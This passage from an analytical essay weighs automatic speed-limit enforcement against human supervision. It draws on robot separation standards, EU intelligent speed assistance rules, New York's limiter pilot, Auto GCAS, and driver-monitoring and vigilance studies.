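S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can move while the system reacts and the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a body part, such as an outstretched arm, that can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

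Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed the specification assumes, while the robot moves towards her at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. The last three terms add up to 0.3 metres. The table compares this system with one in which a supervisor watching the robot takes 1.5 seconds to notice the person and press a stop button.

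| Term | With a sensor (0.1 s) | With a supervisor (1.5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| S_h, person's movement | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.8 = 2.88 m |
| S_r, robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 1.50 m |
| S_s, robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r, allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 4.83 m |

Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres to the distance they must keep apart, because the person and the robot are both moving. With the sensor, a person can work just over a metre from the running robot, but with the supervisor they must stay nearly five metres away, so the two can hardly share a workspace. Slowing the robot does not solve this, because the person still walks 2.4 metres in 1.5 seconds.

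The comparison is sensitive to its assumptions. According to the trade site Drives and Controls, ISO 13855, a related standard on where to place safety sensors, uses an approach speed of 2 m/s in some cases. That would raise the first total to 1.35 metres. The supervisor's 1.5 seconds is also an assumption, and it applies to someone who is watching closely and expects to have to act. The formula also doesn't account for the ability of a person near the robot to see it and step back.

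A robot can also calculate a permitted speed from the distance to the nearest person, much as a train does from the distance to a curve. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. With the paper's values of 1.6 m/s for the person's speed, 0.15 seconds for the reaction time, 0.25 metres for the margin and 2.5 m/s² for braking, the robot may approach at about 1.4 m/s when the person is two metres away and about 0.6 m/s at one metre, and it must stop at about half a metre.

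Parma and colleagues also measured how much this protection reduces output. They simulated a robot picking up and putting down objects for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. Under the usual formula, the robot worked at 15 per cent of normal speed on average and completed 41 cycles. A version that could move around the person completed 994, but it strayed far from its planned path, which could be dangerous in a crowded workspace. The gap depends on how often the person came near, and the researchers were testing alternatives of their own. Still, a factory that loses most of its output to automatic slowing has a strong reason to move the sensor, widen its tolerances or keep people out.

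Some of these stops protect nobody. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that ordinary sensors can hardly tell a person from a driverless cart, so a robot slows for the cart as it would for a person. A human supervisor would see the difference at once. The researchers propose thermal cameras, which detected people up to four metres away in their tests.

A system separate from the robot's own controller can make these decisions. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes one that watches the robot and the people around it. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier test version built by engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This version uses laser scanners to measure people's positions and speeds, calculates the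 safe distance and orders the robot to stop or restart. Keeping the two systems separate is valuable because a fault in the software that moves the robot need not affect the software that stops it. The equivalent for a self-driving vehicle would be a speed limiter that does not rely on the driving software to read the speed limit correctly.

### Speed limits as safety functions

A speed limit written into a robot's program is not safe to rely on, because a programming error might remove it. A safety function is a part of the control system that engineers have designed and checked specifically to reduce a risk. One such function monitors the robot's speed and stops the robot if it exceeds a safety-rated limit, regardless of the program's commands.

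The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 treats speed monitoring as a safety function in its own right, as Hartmann and colleagues explain. It also adds functions that limit the time or distance a robot needs to stop. These limits support the separation formula, which gives the wrong result if a heavy load makes the robot stop more slowly than expected. The standard also requires checks on the settings themselves, including checksums, which show whether a stored value has changed.

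One of the limits is a "reduced speed" of no more than 250 mm/s. A technician teaching a robot a new movement may need to stand beside it, inside the fence that normally keeps people out. At 250 mm/s the robot moves about 38 centimetres in 1.5 seconds, whereas at 2 m/s it would move three metres. The lower speed gives the technician enough time to react. An automatic limit can therefore make human supervision workable, so the two are not always alternatives.

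The standard also allows a faster manual mode for checking a program, but the technician then has to hold a three-position enabling switch. The robot moves only while the switch is in its middle position. If he lets go or clenches his hand in alarm, the robot stops without him having to find a stop button or the control system having to detect a problem.

Mobile robots come under a different standard, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. These usually carry a scanner that detects people in their path, and the area it scans has to be longer at higher speeds. A truck that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.7 metres to stop from 1 m/s, but 2.4 metres from 2 m/s. If the truck measures its speed as 1 m/s when it is really 2 m/s, it will detect a person too late to stop, even if the scanner works perfectly. Speed measurement therefore has to be as reliable as the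 system that detects people.

Neither standard covers most machines that the public encounters. ISO 10218 excludes products for the home and service robots that deal with the public, so its rules are evidence of what engineers expect in a factory, where employers can train people and control who comes in.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

Engineers express the required reliability as a maximum rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that leave the safety function unable to work when needed. Such a failure hurts someone only if a person is in danger before anyone notices the fault.

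For most industrial robots, the 2025 standard requires "performance level d" or its near equivalent, "safety integrity level 2". Either means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A lower level is enough for small robots that weigh no more than 10 kg, exert no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 mm/s. The target for ETCS onboard equipment is much stricter, at one dangerous failure per billion hours. The table applies these rates to 10,000 machines that each run for 5,000 hours a year.

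| Equipment | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Expected failures a year in 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Small, slow robot (performance level b) | 3 to 10 in a million | 150 to 500 |
| Other industrial robot (performance level d) | 0.1 to 1 in a million | 5 to 50 |
| ETCS onboard equipment | 1 in a billion | 0.05, or one every 20 years |

Nobody can demonstrate such rates by testing alone. To be 95 per cent confident that a function fails less than once in a million hours, an engineer would have to run it for about three million hours without a failure, which is more than 340 years on a single machine. The ETCS target would take three billion hours. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts, the amount of duplication and the share of faults that the system can detect. They also have to follow rules for designing and testing software, because it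 doesn't wear out and so has no failure rate like that of a physical part.

A driver who meets one restriction an hour and misses one in 100,000 fails 10,000 times as often as the ETCS target of one failure in a billion hours allows. But the European Railway Agency explains that the target applies only to whether the equipment orders the brakes to come on when it should, given the information it has received. It doesn't cover brakes that perform badly or a restriction that somebody typed in wrongly. Both can be far more common than once in a billion hours, and a safety case based only on the equipment's failure rate would miss them.

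### Which premises remain open

Arithmetic largely establishes the first premise, and a handful of accidents establish the second, but the sizes involved remain uncertain. Estimating how many deaths enforcement could prevent at a particular place requires both the number of approaches and the share of misses that cause harm.

The third premise needs testing for both the supervisor and the machine. In the robot example, the sensor's large advantage depends on the assumption that a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to respond. Experiments can show whether supervisors are that quick or notice the breach at all. The machine is faster only if it has the right limit, including any that a repair crew set up that morning.

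The fourth premise holds only when the equipment is installed, switched on and able to stop the vehicle. Railways allow drivers to isolate it, workers sometimes defeat it, and installation can take so long that a line is left unprotected for years. Accident records can show how often these things happen if someone has also counted the journeys on which enforcement worked.

A fifth premise, which supporters seldom state, is that adding enforcement leaves everything else as safe as it was. But people might check less carefully because they expect the machine to catch their mistakes, or a machine might brake hard for a limit that does not exist and cause a collision behind it. If either happened often, enforcement could save fewer lives than the other four premises suggest, even if all four were true.

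## The case for combining enforcement with human judgement

Supporters of a combined approach want the machine to enforce the limit by default and a person to be able to override it for a reason, because each can correct mistakes the other is likely to make. A driver who falls asleep or forgets a sign won't override the machine, so the limit stays in force. If the map gives a motorway the limit of the road beside it, a driver who notices the error can override the machine.

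Combining enforcement with human judgement works only if people override limits that are wrong and leave correct ones alone. Engineers have tried several ways to achieve this. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in cars lets the driver override it at any time. Ground-collision systems in fighter aircraft intervene only at the last moment, so the pilot rarely has a reason to override them. Driver monitoring lets the driver choose the speed but requires her to pay attention.

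### Speed limiters that give way to the driver

Under Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, new models of car, van, lorry and bus have needed intelligent speed assistance (ISA) since July 2022, and all new vehicles sold have needed it since July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* sets the technical rules. The vehicle finds the speed limit with a camera, an electronic map or both, and shows it to the driver. If the vehicle exceeds the limit, it must respond in one of four ways, and the manufacturer chooses which.

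| Response | When it starts | How long it lasts | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then a sound | Light within 1.5 s, sound after 3 to 6 s | Sound stops within 5 s | The car keeps speeding |
| Flashing light, then a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal | Light within 1.5 s, pedal after 3 to 6 s | Pedal stops within 12 s | The car may keep speeding |
| Accelerator pedal pushes back | Within 1.5 s | Stops within 20 s | The car may keep speeding |
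| Speed control | Within 1.5 s | Until the driver overrides it | The car slows to the limit |

Only speed control is automatic enforcement. A manufacturer can meet the law with a five-second warning sound, so a car with intelligent speed assistance (ISA) may do no more than warn the driver.

A driver overrides speed control by pressing the accelerator harder, and the rules forbid designs that require her to push it to the floor. The control then stays off until the car slows to the limit, she releases the accelerator for more than six seconds, or the car detects a lower limit. She can also switch ISA off completely, but it turns on again when she next starts the car.

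Speed control can also act much later than train protection. The rules give the car up to two seconds after it passes a sign to recognise the new limit, and another 1.5 seconds to begin slowing. A car that enters a 30 mph zone at 50 mph could travel 78 metres before it starts to slow. It would need another 53 metres to reach 30 mph at 3 m/s², the hardest deceleration the rules allow, and more if it only cuts engine power. The European Train Control System would have slowed a train before it reached the restriction. A driver with ISA still has to look ahead to obey the limit from the sign onwards.

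The car must identify the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80 per cent on each type of road. The requirement does not cover damaged or hidden signs, or signs in fog, heavy rain or snow. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) describes a test of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre. The worst car identified the correct limit for 91.3 per cent of the distance, but at only 74.3 per cent of the places where the limit changed. The best car's figures were 98.39 and 90.3 per cent.

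The two measures differ because a car can recover from an error. If it misses a sign at the start of a one-kilometre zone and detects the correct limit 100 metres later, it scores 90 per cent by distance, although it was wrong when it should have slowed. For enforcement, the lower figure matters more. All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 100 mph. If adaptive cruise control followed them, the car could brake or accelerate sharply.

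Thatcham argues that these errors lead drivers to switch ISA off. That is plausible, but the test measured the cars' accuracy, not the drivers' behaviour. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objected to audible warnings for a similar reason in its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)*. It cited a survey by the European carmakers' association, which found that drivers would be 90 per cent likely to turn them off. The survey measured what people expect to do, which is weak evidence of what they will do once they own the car.

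The European rules provide for better evidence. Manufacturers have to report how much driving people do with intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on and off, and how much they do while observing or overriding the speed limit it detects. National authorities then had to send combined figures to the European Commission every six months for two years from July 2024. These figures can show how often drivers override ISA, but not how often they had a good reason to.

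### What happened when New York fitted limiters

The largest American trial used a stricter design. New York City fitted about 500 of its vehicles with devices that stop drivers from accelerating once they are a set amount above the speed limit. Drivers cannot switch the device off, but they can press a dashboard button to suspend it for 15 seconds in an emergency, after a malfunction, or when they have to merge with fast traffic.

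Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024), in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation*, compared 270 of these vehicles with 270 others, mostly of the same make, model and year, over the 60 days before and after the city activated each device. A van in a traffic jam can't speed, so they counted only the time when a vehicle was within 5 mph of the limit or above it, which was 21 per cent of the driving.

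For most of the trial, the city set the devices to act at 11 mph above the limit. Vehicles spent 3.17 per cent of the counted time above that threshold before activation and about 1.1 per cent afterwards, a reduction of 64 per cent. The reduction was about 50 per cent on roads with a 25 mph limit and 82 per cent on roads with a 50 mph limit. A separate group of 130 vehicles with a history of speeding showed a similar reduction.

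The drivers spent as much time below the threshold, travelling up to 11 mph too fast, as they had before. The city chose the margin to help drivers accept the device, but it works like an override that everyone has in advance and can use all day. Some supervised driving systems give the driver a similar margin through a speed offset.

The results also show that drivers cannot have used the override button to exceed the threshold for more than about 1.1 per cent of the counted time. The true share was probably lower, because a vehicle also exceeds the threshold when it rolls downhill or enters a slower zone. The combined approach most needs to count the overrides that drivers might make because the device's map is wrong, such as when it shows 25 mph on a 50 mph road. The figures would not include these overrides, because the researchers corrected such map errors before they counted speeding.

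London's results with similar equipment are just as encouraging. Yahoodik and colleagues report that the share of time buses with ISA spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 14.91 to 0.95 per cent on one route and from 17.77 to 3.32 per cent on another. More recent evidence comes from interviews with the managers of eight American fleets. One estimated that preventable collisions had fallen by 30 per cent, according to *ISA best practices* (2026), guidance from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. That is a single estimate, and fleets that dislike ISA may drop it before they can be interviewed. The study behind the guidance, *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, found that drivers accepted ISA more as they used it. The managers' main difficulty was inaccurate speed limits near where limits change, which is also where Thatcham's three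 cars did worst.

These drivers all worked for an organisation that had chosen the device and could require them to use it. Private owners in Europe can turn ISA off at the start of every journey, so New York's 64 per cent is a poor forecast of what European law will achieve.

### Enforcement that waits until the last moment

A machine that intervenes only when an accident is otherwise almost certain will rarely obstruct someone with a good reason for what she is doing. Aircraft makers have explored this idea for decades.

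Flight-envelope protection keeps an airliner within the speeds, angles and forces it can safely withstand. On Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, the computers normally limit the bank angle to 67 degrees and the load to 2.5 times gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. On Boeing's 777, the control wheel resists if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can overpower it.

Airbus's method lets a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Boeing's lets her exceed the limit if she judges that the alternative is worse. It is hard to tell from accident rates which method is better, because the two companies' aircraft also differ in age, routes and much of their other equipment.

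A hard limit depends on accurate sensor data. In 2014, two sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao. Their readings falsely indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, so the computers pushed its nose down, and it lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots eventually disabled the protection by switching off some of the equipment that supplied the data. Pilots therefore need a way to disable even a limit that they cannot override with the stick.

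The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) waits longer than either. It is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These account for 26 per cent of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The pilot may be unconscious from the force of a turn, disoriented, or concentrating on a target.

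The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times gravity. The pilot can interrupt this manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick.

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon turn off a system that kept pulling them up. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says one design rule for Auto GCAS is that it "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions."

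Automatic recovery can interfere less than a warning because it doesn't have to leave time for the pilot to react. In a simplified example, an aircraft dives at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second and pulls out at five times gravity. One of those five offsets the aircraft's weight, so the radius of its curve is the speed squared divided by four times gravity, or about 1,020 metres. It loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres, before it is level. If the pilot takes two seconds to react, the aircraft drops another 200 metres, so a warning would have to sound at about 337 metres, while automatic recovery could start at 137. A pilot who meant to start pulling out at 250 metres would hear the warning on every dive, but the automatic system would never interrupt her. The real system also has to allow for the time it takes to roll level and for errors in its map.

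The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. A warning or an override could not have helped one F-16 pilot, who, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre before the system rolled the aircraft upright.

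Both counts come from organisations that built the system, and both are given without the number of flying hours, unnecessary recoveries or crashes that it failed to prevent. Each save is still fairly strong evidence that Auto GCAS prevented a crash, because it waits so long to act that the pilot had very little time left to recover the aircraft. Braking by positive train control (PTC) is weaker evidence, because the driver may have been about to break a limit without causing any harm.

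Waiting until the last moment to intervene suits hazards with a known threshold. An automatic system can wait before stopping a pilot from hitting the ground, because the terrain is mapped and the pilot has no good reason to hit it. Train protection works in a similar way on the approach to a curve, because engineers can calculate the speed at which a train will overturn. A 20 mph limit outside a school has no such threshold. Each extra mile an hour makes a death somewhat more likely, so a limiter that acted only when a collision was imminent would just be an emergency brake. Temporary restrictions are even harder to enforce, because the computer needs an up-to-date map.

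### Enforcing the driver's attention

Carmakers that sell supervised driving systems mostly rely on the driver to notice when something is wrong, so they have tried to make sure she is watching. Driver monitoring uses sensors in the steering wheel to detect her hands, or a camera to track her head and eyes. If she seems inattentive, the car first shows a message, then adds sounds or vibrations. Some cars eventually slow down and lock her out of the system.

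The NTSB called for minimum standards after a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's supervised driving system, steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, in 2018. It accelerated and, at about 71 mph, hit a crash attenuator, a roadside cushion that had already collapsed and no longer worked. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, died. Graham (2023), in *Is Automated Driving Part of a Safe System Approach?*, a presentation by a member of the NTSB's board, sets out the resulting recommendations:

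- H-20-3 asks the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring. The standards should minimise inattention, prevent automation complacency and allow for foreseeable misuse.
- H-20-4 asks the regulator to require monitoring that meets those standards in all new passenger vehicles with Level 2 automation.

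Fortune (2024) reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards on 14 existing systems and found one "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor".

How drivers respond to monitoring over time is harder to test. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, lent Tesla Model 3 cars to 14 people who had never used a supervised driving system and recorded them for a month. The cars used small turning forces on the wheel as a sign that the driver was holding it. If a car detected none, it showed a text message and a flashing blue light on the central screen, then beeped if the driver didn't respond. If the driver still didn't respond, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down, and disabled Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip.

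The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts. Two opposite trends appeared between the first and fourth weeks:

| Alerts per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended at the first, visual stage | 262 | 331 | Up 26% |
| Went on to a later stage | 4.2 | 1.5 | Down 64% |

The video suggests that the drivers became less attentive, although the second row alone could give the opposite impression. In the seconds around the visual alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and glances away from the road and the screen rose by 9 points. By week four, drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. They had learned how long they could ignore the car and how little input it required. On 126 occasions they used a knee or another part of the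 body instead of their hands.

The monitoring made mistakes too. In 52 per cent of the visual alerts that the researchers could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but hadn't turned it enough for the sensor to register. The alerts also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. Drivers looked towards the road for 77 per cent of the time just before a visual alert, but only 56 per cent during it.

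The study had only 14 participants, 12 of them men, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers analysed behaviour around alerts rather than over whole trips, so they couldn't show that attention fell overall or that crashes became more likely. The cars also did not yet use their cabin cameras to monitor drivers, which would at least have exposed someone who nudged the wheel while reading a phone.

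### Do eyes on the road show that a driver has noticed the speed?

Even a perfect camera would show only where the driver is looking. Mueller and colleagues point out that no system on the market can detect what she is thinking. To realise that the car is speeding, she has to see a speed limit sign, remember the limit, know the car's speed and compare the two. She could watch the road for ten minutes without doing any of this, and experiments on vigilance give some reason to expect such lapses.

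Checking the speed may even count against a Model 3 driver, who has to look away from the road to see it on the central screen. The researchers could not reliably tell these glances from glances made to choose music, and a camera in the car could not reliably tell them apart either.

A carmaker could monitor something closer to the task, for instance by prompting the driver to confirm the new limit whenever it falls. But a driver who has to confirm a limit 20 times an hour will probably learn to do so without reading it. A mechanism that holds the car to the limit would work whether or not the driver had noticed the change, so monitoring is better suited to hazards for which no such mechanism exists.

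### When overriding becomes a habit

The main objection to the combined approach is that people will override so routinely that enforcement becomes a warning again. Suppose a speed limiter intervenes 1,000 times. The table shows what happens if a driver overrides 90 per cent of the wrong limits, while the limiter's accuracy and how often she overrides correct limits vary.

| Situation | Wrong limits | Correct limits she overrides | Justified overrides | Unjustified overrides |
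|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate limiter, careful driver | 25% | 5% | 225 | 38 |
| Accurate limiter, careful driver | 1% | 5% | 9 | 50 |
| Inaccurate limiter, habitual override | 25% | 90% | 225 | 675 |

In the bottom row, the limiter enforces only one in ten correct limits. The driver may have learned to override it because it is often wrong. Better maps would therefore give her less practice at overriding, as well as reducing the number of wrong limits.

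In the middle row, where the limiter is accurate, about 85 per cent of her overrides are mistakes, even though her judgement is as good as in the row above. Designers can therefore justify making overrides harder as the limits become more reliable.

Under Britain's Automatic Warning System, the driver has to press a button at every caution signal to keep the brakes off. After thousands of presses, this can become so habitual that pressing the button is poor evidence that he has understood the signal. Drivers override the Train Protection and Warning System only in unusual situations, so they have less chance to form the habit. However, railway staff have bypassed train protection in other ways.

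Enforcement is still useful when drivers override it out of habit, because a sleeping driver won't press the override and the machine will stop the vehicle. It can fail to stop a driver who is awake and overrides it out of routine, or who pushes the accelerator harder without realising that the limiter has intervened. A separate override button, as in New York, at least makes overriding deliberate.

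Supporters reply that designers can keep overrides rare by recording them, limiting how long they last, or requiring a second person's approval. Employers can use the records to see who overrides most often and where. If 50 drivers override at the same junction, the map is probably wrong there, but a manager should talk to a driver who overrides everywhere. Such records are difficult to keep for private cars because European rules protect drivers' privacy. The rules forbid ISA from continuously recording or keeping data on particular speeding incidents, except where other functions or laws require it. Manufacturers can report overall ratios, but these don't show whether the map or the driver is at fault.

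Time limits make a long override tedious. A driver would have to press New York's 15-second button 40 times to speed for ten minutes. European speed control has no such timer, so a driver who overrides it at the start of a motorway could stay above the limit for an hour if she kept her foot down and the limit didn't fall. The right duration depends on why the driver needs the override. Fifteen seconds is enough to merge with traffic, but not to drive across a county whose map is out of date.

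A second authorisation is better suited to longer exceptions. A train standing at a failed signal can usually wait a few minutes for the signaller's permission to pass it, but someone merging onto a motorway can't. The second person also has to know something the driver doesn't, such as whether another train is on the line. A signaller who relies on the driver's description, or approves every request, adds a delay but very little protection. Railways could check for this by recording how many requests signallers grant and refuse.

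## Do supervisors notice a broken limit and respond in time?

A supervisor can keep a machine within a speed limit only if she notices that it is about to go too fast and acts while it can still slow down in time. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) came close to testing both abilities in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, which reports two driving-simulator experiments with 24 and 27 participants.

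In the first experiment, participants drove through a town where nine sets of traffic lights turned red as they approached. In some drives, the car controlled its own speed and steering, either for the whole drive or only around junctions. It normally slowed to 3 km/h for a red light, but at two junctions in each of these drives it slowed only to 11 km/h. The automation then switched off without warning 12 to 20 metres before the junction, so the car ran the red light unless the driver braked.

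Ten of the 24 drivers ran at least one red light when the car drove itself only around junctions, and two of them ran both. Drivers therefore missed 12 of the 48 failures, or 25 per cent. Eight drivers ran a red light when the car drove itself all the way. In the fully manual drives, only four drivers ran any of the nine red lights. If each ran just one, drivers missed about 2 per cent of the lights.

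The same people did well when the danger was easy to see. A pedestrian or a dog walked into the road in 96 drives, and only one of those drives ended in a collision. In the second experiment, drivers braked about a second after a red "stop" image appeared, with or without automation.

Drivers had time to brake at most of the red lights they missed. At 11 km/h the car took roughly four to six and a half seconds to reach the junction, several times longer than drivers needed to brake for the stop image. They probably didn't realise that anything was wrong, because the car was rolling slowly towards a red light, much as it did on a normal approach, and gave no message that it had switched itself off.

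The researchers had also warned the drivers that the automation could fail at any time, and the drivers had to intervene about every three minutes. A supervisor on a real road would have less reason to expect a failure. But running a red light in a simulator hurts nobody, so some drivers may have noticed the failure and not bothered to brake.

### Why a wrong speed is hard to see

The car in this experiment was moving slowly, so the results don't directly show whether supervisors notice speeding. Researchers seem to have rarely made an automated car exceed a posted limit and measured whether the driver noticed. They usually make it leave its lane or head for an obstacle. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, the car steers towards a motorcycle.

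Evidence from actual driving is harder to interpret. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) cites earlier work in which drivers were more likely to exceed posted limits when they used adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance, particularly when the car kept to a speed the driver had set earlier and did not adjust to a change in the road. Those drivers may have missed the new limit or willingly broken it. Tesla drivers quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* switched the automation off so that they could exceed the limit, for instance to overtake. An experiment on speeding would therefore have to record whether drivers braked and ask them what they thought the limit was.

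A wrong speed is probably harder to notice than a steering error, because the view through the windscreen changes when a car drifts out of its lane but barely changes when it continues at 50 mph into a 30 mph zone. The driver may also have passed the speed limit sign half a minute earlier.

### Rare errors and false alarms

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a supervisor might miss a broken limit. She may be unable to tell it from normal driving, or she may see some signs of trouble but decide that they don't justify braking.

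The theory assumes that each situation gives her an impression of how likely it is that something is wrong. These impressions vary randomly around one average when all is well and around a higher average when the vehicle is breaking a limit. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, *d′*. She intervenes when the impression is more than *x* standard deviations above the all-is-well average, and *x* is her threshold. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, then

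share of breaches she catches = Φ(d′ − x)

share of normal situations in which she intervenes needlessly = Φ(−x)

With a sensitivity of 2, a neutral threshold lies halfway between the averages, at *x* = 1. A supervisor using this threshold catches 84 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 16 per cent of normal situations. If she raises the threshold by one standard deviation, to *x* = 2, these figures fall to 50 and 2.3 per cent.

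Breaches are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many needless interventions. In the table's hypothetical example, an automated car approaches 10,000 speed restrictions and fails to slow for ten.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (x) | Breaches caught, out of 10 | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8.4 | 1,585 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 227 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 4 | 3 | 8.4 | 13 |

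A supervisor who braked needlessly 1,585 times would annoy her passengers and might cause a collision behind her, so she has good reason to become stricter. How strict she should be depends on how rare breaches are and how much each kind of mistake costs. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β is the odds against a breach, multiplied by the cost of a needless intervention and divided by the cost of a missed breach. In the example, the odds against a breach are 999 to 1. If both mistakes cost the same, the best threshold is about 4.5, and she would catch fewer than 1 per cent of breaches. The neutral threshold is best only if a miss is 999 times as costly as a needless intervention.

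So a supervisor can miss most breaches while acting sensibly. If her employer tells her that misses are unacceptable, she may lower her threshold for braking, but then she will also brake needlessly more often. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the employer has to increase her sensitivity, as in the last row of the table.

A better display might help supervisors notice a broken limit. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers handled silent failures better when the car projected its planned path on to the windscreen. Showing the car's planned speed at the next sign could similarly help a driver who has seen the sign. The display would have to show the planned speed rather than just confirm that the car is obeying its map. If the map gives a limit of 50 mph where the sign shows 30, a message that the car is within the limit would make the error harder to detect.

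The calculation simplifies by treating each restriction as a single decision. A supervisor who is unsure can keep watching, and the evidence becomes clearer the longer the car fails to slow, but waiting leaves less distance for braking.

### How attention changes over minutes

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement.

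Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, found something similar in a simulated self-driving car. Participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, their detection rate fell sharply, and they reacted more slowly to the hazards they did detect.

Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a later test of 60 drivers by the same researchers. The car drove itself at 60 mph along a foggy road, passing other cars that had stopped at junctions. About one in 19 of these stuck out into its lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one that did. Detection fell by 7 to 21 per cent over 40 minutes, depending on how many cars drivers had to check and whether they knew which side to look at. Even in the first ten minutes, the best group caught only about 88 per cent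 of the hazards.

Most of the fall came between the first and second ten-minute periods. Drivers also raised fewer false alarms as time went on, which suggests that they had become stricter about what counted as a hazard. Their practice drive may have contributed, because dangerous cars were almost twice as common in it. But a stricter threshold can't explain why sensitivity, the drivers' ability to tell dangerous cars from safe ones, also fell.

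The task was harder than ordinary supervision because each stopped car was visible for only about a third of a second, while a supervisor has several seconds to notice a speeding car. But it was also easier, because the drivers knew exactly what to look for and met a hazard every 38 or 75 seconds on average, depending on the group, whereas a supervisor may go weeks before her car misses a speed limit.

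*Mind the road* provides some evidence against a large effect. It recorded brain activity and responses to hazards during manual and partially automated driving in a simulator, and found no overall effect of time or automation on response times. Response times did rise slightly over time in the automated drives but stayed fairly steady in the manual ones. This pattern is in the same direction as Greenlee's results but much weaker.

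Tiredness may also matter more for a supervisor than for a driver. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared the two tasks in people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules. They felt sleepier, reacted more slowly, had more lapses of attention and involuntarily fell asleep more often when supervising than when driving, probably because driving helped keep them awake.

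Researchers disagree about why supervisors become less vigilant, and the remedy depends on the cause. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, argue that monotonous roads give supervisors too little to do. If so, an extra task could help. Greenlee and his colleagues instead favour the explanation that watching for rare errors wears people out. Their drivers did better when they had fewer cars to check, and rated the work as demanding and stressful. If this explanation is right, an extra task might make things worse, and supervisors would need rest.

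Both explanations may be right in different conditions. Greenlee's drivers had to judge 15 or 30 cars a minute, while someone supervising a car on an empty motorway may have nothing to judge for ten minutes. Under either explanation, rest breaks would have to be frequent. If the main loss in performance comes after ten minutes, as it did for the 60 drivers, changing supervisors every two hours would hardly help.

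### How attention changes over weeks

Even when they are fresh, people may check a system less because it has usually worked, a problem called automation complacency. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator with the harder, unusual cases and less practice. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested people who monitored an automatic system while doing other tasks. Participants missed more of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

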